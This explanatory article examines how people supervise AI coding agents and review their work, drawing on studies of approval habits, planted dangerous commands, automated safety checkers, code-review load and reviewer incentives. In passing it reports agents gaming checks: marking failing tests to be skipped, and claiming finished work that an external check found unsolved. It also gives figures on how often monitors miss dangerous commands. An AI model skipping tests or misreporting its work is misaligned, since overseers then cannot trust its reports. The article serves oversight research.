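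The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make up for the several seconds the actual operator had spent looking away. The Board described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and it criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

Automation does not draw everyone's attention away this way. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with only some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

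A developer usually has far more time to react than the pilots or the Uber operator had. But when she returns to a long run, she can be in the same position as the captain, facing a screen full of messages without knowing how the work got to that point.

### How people supervise Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides extensive evidence on how people supervise AI agents. Anthropic published it in February 2026, using records from its own coding agent. By default at the time, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on full automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

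Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Most of this supervision happens over short periods, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew to over 45 minutes, but only one turn in a thousand lasted that long. These long turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined or people had returned from holiday projects to smaller tasks at work.

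Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt more often. They may have become used to an agent that usually works and stopped paying attention, as research on complacency would predict. In that case, they interrupt when they happen to notice something or get tired of waiting. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop examining every step and watch for the moments when they need to act. Interrupting a working agent requires at least some attention, so the rise in interruptions counts against the idea that they have stopped watching altogether.

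The rate at which people interrupt doesn't show whether they interrupted the right turns. Suppose ten of every hundred turns go wrong, and an experienced user interrupts nine of the hundred. Her rate would be 9% whether she stopped nine of the ten bad turns or stopped one bad turn and eight good ones that seemed slow.

Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue on their own, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

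Something other than experience may also explain the difference. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start, and they may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because the default setting required approval for every action, some of the increase in automatic approval may just come from people finding the setting they wanted.

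A fall in interventions is equally hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It looks as if the agent became more capable and needed less help, although the success rate is based on the model's own classification of sessions. The same fall would be more worrying if the success rate had stayed constant.

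To tell selective intervention from lapsed attention, researchers would need to know which runs deserved an interruption. They could plant mistakes of different severity in long runs and record which runs supervisors stopped, and how quickly. Supervisors who intervene selectively should stop bad runs far more often than good ones, and catch the most serious mistakes most reliably. If supervisors' attention has lapsed, they should interrupt good runs about as often as bad ones, and miss more mistakes as the run goes on. Researchers could also pause the agent without warning and ask the supervisor what the agent is doing and will do next. Experiments on situation awareness have used this method for decades.

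The study also covers other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models, where people seem to be less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to stop doing this on the tasks that are hardest to understand afterwards.

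### A dangerous command that most people approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that planted mistakes in requests for approval rather than in long runs. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured.

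Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The August announcement was also promoting auto mode, an alternative to human approval in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published counts, when combined, show that human review would have added little.

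| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point, and 110 would still have got past both.

The exact figure of 13.6% probably does not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The announcement also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

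The company's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. So for many people, the realistic alternative to automatic checking was a quick click or no check at all.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are far more likely than others to contain problems.

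The outside company Apollo Research tested the checker with artificial attacks. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checking is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed in the main experiment. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, which protects users even when both they and the checker miss something.

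On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Most new users therefore no longer approve each action by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

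### Fewer prompts and better ones

When people approve everything, the obvious response is to ask them less often. Suppose the developer's agents make 1,000 requests a week, and one of them is dangerous. At ten seconds each, she needs almost three hours to read them all. If software handles the routine requests and passes her 20, she can spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. But she never sees what the software wrongly lets through. If it catches 89% of dangerous requests, as in the experiment, it would miss one about every nine weeks.

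The experiment only partly supports the idea that people will pay more attention if they get fewer requests. Testers refused less often as requests accumulated, which suggests that many prompts in a row wear people down. But even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. Tiredness can't explain most of those approvals, so cutting requests would probably not be enough.

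How often people push back also seems to depend on what the agent asks about. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference doesn't measure safety, since people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, but it does show that these users often push back when asked about the direction of the work. A plan describes the work in terms they can judge, before the agent has done anything they would have to undo.

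A single command may be harder to judge than a plan because its effect depends on where it runs. When a request does need a person's approval, "this deletes 4,000 customer orders and cannot be undone" would help the developer more than the command alone. This is a reasonable inference from the difference between plans and permissions, but the experiment did not test different wordings.

In auto mode, when the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval. The user then has to approve actions when the agent is already having trouble, though she may know little about what led up to it.

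### Agents that ask when they are unsure

An agent can also stop itself before anyone notices a problem. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, it asked more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder.

The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). Offering a choice fits well with the research on degrees of automation, because the supervisor has to think about the options and decide. She is then less likely to come back to finished work without knowing about the main decision behind it.

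The figures don't show that the agent asked at the right moments. It may have asked unnecessary questions and gone ahead confidently where it should have stopped. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and adds that product features may affect how often the agent asks. Questions also don't help when an agent reports unfinished work as complete without expressing doubt.

The Tempe vehicle had the same limit, since its software didn't recognise the danger until it was too late for a useful warning. A supervisor who relies on an agent's questions therefore needs another way to catch mistakes the agent doesn't recognise, such as a separate monitor or occasional checks at unpredictable times.

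### Taking the work back for a while

Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and later research supports a similar practice for maintaining attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. The paper contributes a computer model of human performance that reproduces this effect, as well as the effects of task complexity and changes in the automation's reliability.

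The system can return control to the supervisor on a fixed schedule, at particular events, or when her performance starts to slip. Particular events, such as every change to the payment code, are easy to plan for. But they occur regardless of whether she is alert or already overloaded, and forcing her to take over while two other agents are waiting could make matters worse.

A developer might do the equivalent by writing one important function herself before handing the rest of a ticket to an agent, or by tracing a failed test by hand before asking the agent to fix it. Either would make her think about the program again.

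The research on returning control is about people who monitor automated systems, and it may not fully apply to agents. An operator who takes over a gauge for ten minutes still has the same gauge to read, but a developer who takes over after an agent has worked for an hour may spend those ten minutes finding out what the program now looks like. It would make more sense for her to take over early in the job, or between one part and the next.

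## Checking finished work

When an agent reports that it has finished, somebody has to decide whether to accept the work. Agents have made writing code much faster, but a person needs about as long as before to read and test a change. Finished work therefore piles up unless the team changes how it reviews.

### One reviewer, twice the work

Suppose a colleague of the developer reviews every change to the online shop. Each review takes him 30 minutes and he has four hours a day for reviewing, so he can review eight changes a day. The team used to produce seven a day. With agents it produces 14, which would take him seven hours to review.

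| End of working day | Changes waiting | Reviewing time needed to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 30 | 15 hours |
| 20 | 120 | 60 hours |

After four weeks, a new change waits 15 working days for its review. There are three ways out.

He can stop the queue from growing by cutting each review to 17 minutes or letting six changes a day through unread, but customers will run into some of the faults he would have caught.

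The company can add reviewers. Reviewing fourteen changes takes seven hours a day, so a second person has to give up three hours of other work. That person also has to know the program well enough to find faults in it.

The team can make checking faster. If each change arrives with a test that saves him from starting the shop and clicking through it, he might do the same check in 15 minutes, or three and a half hours for fourteen changes.

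A manager who counts approvals can't tell cheaper checking from less checking, because both produce 14 approvals a day in about four hours.

### What one company did with twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging adds it to the shared version. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

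The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

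| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Careful review also got slower. Before the rise, 90% of merged pull requests with written human comments took less than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more work skipped this kind of review.

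He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. A fairly steady merge rate shows that most of the extra work was merged. It doesn't show how well reviewers examined that work, because the rate would also stay high if they approved pull requests more readily, regardless of quality.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. A large increase in badly broken changes would probably have raised reverts' share of pull requests, but that share fell slightly. However, people revert a change only when they notice a fault, and they often fix the fault with a new change instead. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or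 new ones. Even if reverts' share stays steady, 3.1 times as many pull requests means 3.1 times as many reverts.

The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage. A more direct test would be to have experienced engineers re-examine random samples of merged changes from before and after the rise, without knowing which period each change came from.

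The pattern is less uniform at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused much of it.

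### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how much of the extra code produced with AI reaches users. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI with similar ones. They found cumulative increases in coding activity of 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total usage did not rise.

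Their explanation is that human work elsewhere in production holds back the gains. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong this effect is, suppose output depends equally on AI effort, *A*, and human effort, *H*, each starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, a standard production formula gives

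output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI effort, it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why writing code even faster may add little output until people can do more of the remaining work.

The company's doubling was in pull requests, which are much closer to coding activity than to releases, so what customers received may have increased far less. Review is only one possible bottleneck, since a release may also have to wait for a product decision or a customer's approval.

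### How fast developers think they are

A team has to measure whether agents still save time after checking and repairs, because developers estimate this badly. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

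The tools have since changed so much that this slowdown no longer seems to hold. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, so it probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably makes developers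 faster now, but it can't say by how much.

People still report very large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase. It could inspect public work from two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

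### What reviewers do with wrong answers

A reviewer with plenty of time can still accept a wrong answer. Much of the randomised evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in AI advice and score the doctors' decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

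Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The course they had taken evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. But no group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second.

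*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

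*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which adopting wrong AI advice did harm in only 0.2% of observations made with AI. This rate isn't directly comparable with the results of the planted-error trials, which look much less reassuring, because it is a share of all observations made with AI, including those in which the advice was right. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases would produce the same rate if people followed its wrong advice a fifth of the time. The planted-error trials measure what happens once the advice is wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

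### When checking is easy

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people rely blindly on AI partly because checking its answers isn't worth their effort. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made checking the suggested path much easier than solving the maze unaided, but helped little when following the explanation took as much work as solving it.

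This has held only partly for newer systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits the maze experiments. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In a randomised study summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A visual explanation may show which part of an image influenced the system without making a wrong conclusion easier to spot.

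Attaching a source to each claim is a popular way to make language models' answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

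The citations helped when the AI system was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the system's correct one 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if no citation seemed to support the system's answer, compared with eight of 23 if one did.

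These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have thought a citation supported an answer because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians saw support, compared with 65.8% where they did not. But a plausible citation can make people feel they have checked an answer when they have only checked that it has a source.

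Evidence is therefore most useful when the reviewer can use it to redo the step that might be wrong. In the refund job, the developer asked for the database search and the calculation for each refund, which she can rerun. A link to the shop's refund policy would look just as reassuring, but she couldn't use it to check the amounts.

### Tests and samples

Tests written before the work starts usually take the least effort of any way to catch a repeated or predictable fault. The computer can run them after every change without using any of the reviewer's time. Writing them beforehand also prevents the author from adjusting them to fit the agent's output.

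Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a reason not to rely on the agent's own report. In 1,750 runs of 50 tasks by four models, one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44%. Jarmak also stresses confirming that the check ran, and that it ran on the version under review. If an agent edits a file after the tests pass, the result no longer applies to the work the reviewer sees. Some agents mark failing tests to be skipped, so it is a good idea to keep the test files where the agent can't change them.

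But tests catch only what somebody thought to test. A discount could come out right in every test while the customer sees it in the wrong currency.

Sampling by risk lets reviewers spend more time on work where a missed fault would do the most harm. Suppose four of the 14 daily changes involve payments or customer data. The reviewer spends 40 minutes on each, which leaves 80 minutes to read four of the other ten changes, chosen at random, for 20 minutes each. In 20 working days he reads 80 low-risk changes and leaves 120 unread. If he finds faults in two of the 80, he should expect about three among the 120, though with so few cases the true number could be from none to about ten.

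The random part matters because it tests the sorting. A reviewer who read only the payment changes would never learn that supposedly harmless ones were causing trouble. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The Swedish mammography trial is the best support for this approach, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

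### A second agent as reviewer

AI code reviewers are getting better quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers weren't told that the changes contained bugs, and a bug counted as found if it appeared among a reviewer's five most serious comments. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%.

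The test includes bugs that people discovered only after the merge, so the original reviewers had probably missed them. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these, the strongest evidence so far for using an AI system as an additional reviewer. But detection fell by up to 25.5% on company code that the models could not have seen in training, partly because finding the company's bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Agents also did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work.

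The measure also leaves out false alarms. Four useless comments and one correct one would count as a success, although a person would have to read all five. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

The strongest objection to AI reviewers is that similar models may share errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches 72% of them, leaving 28. If the reviewer makes the same error as the agent in half of the cases, it misses those 50 and catches 72% of the other 50, or 36. That leaves 64 faulty changes instead of 28.

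The 71.9% figure doesn't resolve this objection, because the changes in the benchmark date back to 2015 and people probably wrote most of them. It measures how well models find people's mistakes, which may differ from how well they find their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models can recognise their own writing and rate it more highly. As a precaution, Yang and colleagues had models from three companies judge whether each reviewer had found the bug. But favouring one's own writing is a different problem from missing the same bug, and it remains uncertain how often coding agents share mistakes.

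More copies of a reviewer may also add little. In the benchmark, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost. The small gain from extra agents could be due to shared errors or poor coordination.

A model from another company is a sensible second reviewer, though it may have learned from much of the same material. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea with 72 physicians with AI training, who received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three different model families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't separate the effect of the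 signal from the effect of showing the usual accuracy, but it suggests that several models can help a person decide what to check more carefully.

It also helps to show the reviewing agent the original ticket and the new code but not the first agent's summary, which could mislead it. Yang and colleagues found that some agents trusted misleading descriptions of a change or misleading comments in its code. Agents in the benchmark also mostly read code and rarely ran it. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns, so a reviewer that must run the program may catch faults it would miss by only reading the code.

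Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team should test it on faults the team already knows about. Jarmak shows that a random sample of past work is a poor test because it may contain too few defects. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set of 40 defective items gives a much steadier result.

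### Half a million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is one of the largest examples of a person accepting agents' work without being able to read it all. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to convert it from the programming language Zig into Rust, and published an account in July 2026. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents worked in four groups of 16 and rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days.

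| Check | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Two critical reviews of each batch of changes before the agents committed it | AI agents |
| About 1,600 errors that stopped the new program from compiling | The Rust compiler found them and agents fixed them, in about 12 hours |
| A million assertions about how Bun should behave | An automated test suite |
| Signs that the agents' process was going wrong | Sumner, who read output by hand and had Claude change the process |
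| The decision to merge | Sumner |

The whole effort took 11 days and added more than a million lines. Sumner would have had to read over 90,000 lines a day to get through them all in that time. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he spent most of those days monitoring the agents' work. When he found a bug, he had Claude correct the process that produced it, which could prevent the same mistake in thousands of other places.

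The compiler and the tests are the best safeguard here against shared errors. A Claude agent might overlook another Claude agent's mistake, but a compiler doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, and the tests could run against both the old and new versions. Sumner began to think he would merge the port only when much of the test suite was passing and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original.

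Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than Bun's latest public release, which supports the claim that the port was in use. *Bun 1.4* notes that Anthropic owns Bun, so the company that sells Claude benefits from the success story. A few quiet weeks are good evidence about ordinary use but provide little evidence about rare faults or how easily people can maintain the code.

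A port is also unusually easy to check because the old program defines the right behaviour. The developer's export button has no earlier version, so somebody has to decide which columns the shop's staff need before any test can show that one is missing.

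## Why careful checking is hard to pay for

The colleague who reviews changes to the online shop could approve all 14 of a day's changes without reading them. If the agents rarely make mistakes, the shop would still run well on most days, and the company couldn't easily tell his approvals from careful ones. Economists call this moral hazard. Because the company can't see how much effort he makes, it has to base his pay on something else, usually the result.

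### The price of a careful check

Suppose checking an item takes time and effort worth *c* to the reviewer, and the AI system gets an item wrong with probability *p*. If he checks an item, he finds and fixes any mistake. The company pays him *R* for each correct item and nothing for the others.

If he checks, he always earns *R* and bears the cost, which leaves him *R* − *c*. If he approves without looking, he earns *R* whenever the AI system was right, or (1 − *p*) × *R* on average. Checking is worth his while only if *R* − *c* is at least (1 − *p*) × *R*, which simplifies to

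*R* ≥ *c* / *p*

Suppose a company pays a worker for each correct item, and checking an item costs him $1 in effort. To make checking worth his while, the company has to pay $10 per correct item when the AI system errs 10% of the time, $100 when it errs 1% of the time and $1,000 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The pay rises, though the work per check stays the same, because he also collects it for items the system got right without him, so a check earns him more only when it catches an error.

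These figures are an illustration, but they agree with a more general model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026). In that model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and each extra bit of effort is harder for him and finds fewer additional mistakes. If the company pays a fixed sum per correct item, the required pay still grows in proportion to 1/*p*. A reviewer who finds only half of the mistakes needs twice the pay of one who finds them all.

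Both calculations assume that the reviewer knows the error rate, cares only about money and effort, and never has to pay the company. Without the last assumption, a flat wage of $1 per item could be enough to make him check. At a 1% error rate, a $100 fine for each mistake he let through would make skipping the check cost him $1 per item on average. Few employees would accept those terms, and at a 0.1% error rate the fine would have to be $1,000.

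### When a worse system costs less

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, even when a person and an AI system would do the best work together, a company may put off adopting better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because people watch it more closely.

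The third response sounds perverse, but the reviewer's example can produce it. Suppose each mistake that gets through costs the company $5,000.

| AI error rate | Pay per item that makes checking worthwhile | Average loss per item without a check | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 | Pay for the check ($10) |
| 1% | $100 | $50 | Skip the check ($50) |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 | Skip the check ($5) |

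The company spends less with a system that errs 10% of the time than with one that errs 1% of the time. This would reverse only if each repair cost more than $400. A check that costs the reviewer $1 would be worth making in all three rows, but the company pays for it only in the first. With a system that errs 0.1% of the time, dropping the check is the cheapest choice of all.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". He recommends making inspection faster and easier, which lowers *c*. He also values people who can judge which tasks the AI system handles well, and this judgement can save far more. Suppose the system gets 1% of items wrong, and the reviewer can recognise the tenth of items that contains all the errors. The error rate in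 that tenth is 10%, so the company pays $10 for each of those items and nothing extra for the rest. The average is $1 per item instead of $100.

### Planting mistakes

Random spot checks don't solve this problem by themselves. At a 1% error rate, if the company verifies one approval in ten and pays only for the verified approvals that are correct, it has to pay $1,000 for each. It saves on verification, but its average payment per item is still $100.

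Yin and colleagues call the general problem incentive collapse. They prove that any pay scheme based only on correct results becomes more and more expensive as the AI system's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. For complicated schemes, they show only that the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. If the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

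At a given error rate, a company may therefore be able to pay much less than *c*/*p*, for example by offering a bonus for a flawless batch. With a 1% error rate, 100 unread items have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. A bonus of $160, or $1.60 per item, would make it worthwhile to check all 100. But the company would have to find out whether every item was right, and a careful reviewer who overlooked one mistake would lose the whole bonus.

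As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the company secretly replace a small share of the AI system's answers with wrong ones and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one he corrects. If the share is *s* and the bonus is *b*, checking is worthwhile when *s* × *b* is at least *c*. With mistakes planted in 5% of items, a $20 bonus is enough. The company then pays an average of $1 per item, plus the cost of preparing the planted mistakes, whether the AI system errs 10% of the time or 0.1%. It pays so much less because nobody can earn the bonus by copying the AI system's answer.

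Planted mistakes have to look real, or reviewers may learn to spot them and ignore other mistakes. The paper suggests creating them by altering the system's answers, or reusing the system's past mistakes that people corrected. Past mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but a company may not have enough of them.

The evidence for the scheme comes from theory and simulation. In tests with the same statistical precision, combining planted mistakes with a careful choice of which items to label cut the budget by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. However, the tests simulated reviewers with a formula that assumed they all respond to pay in the same known way. Real reviewers might resent the planted mistakes. If a reviewer missed a planted bug in software, the company would also have to remove it before customers ran into it.

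An older way to monitor workers is to give some tasks to several people, as Bohren and Kravitz (2013) propose in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*. This works less well when everyone uses the same AI system, because two reviewers who both accept its wrong answer will agree with each other. To avoid this, at least one of them would have to work without seeing the AI's answer.

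### What 181 recruiters did

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to choose candidates for a software job that required mathematical ability. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications and decided which candidates to invite to an interview. The applications were based on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was at mathematics.

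He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their system was. They judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Only the last 32 applications counted. All recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

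The table adds the estimated effect of each system to the averages for recruiters who worked without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI system | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

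Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications, the study's other measure of effort. The group with the 85% system spent about as long as the group without AI, so the difference seems to come mostly from the weaker system making people more careful.

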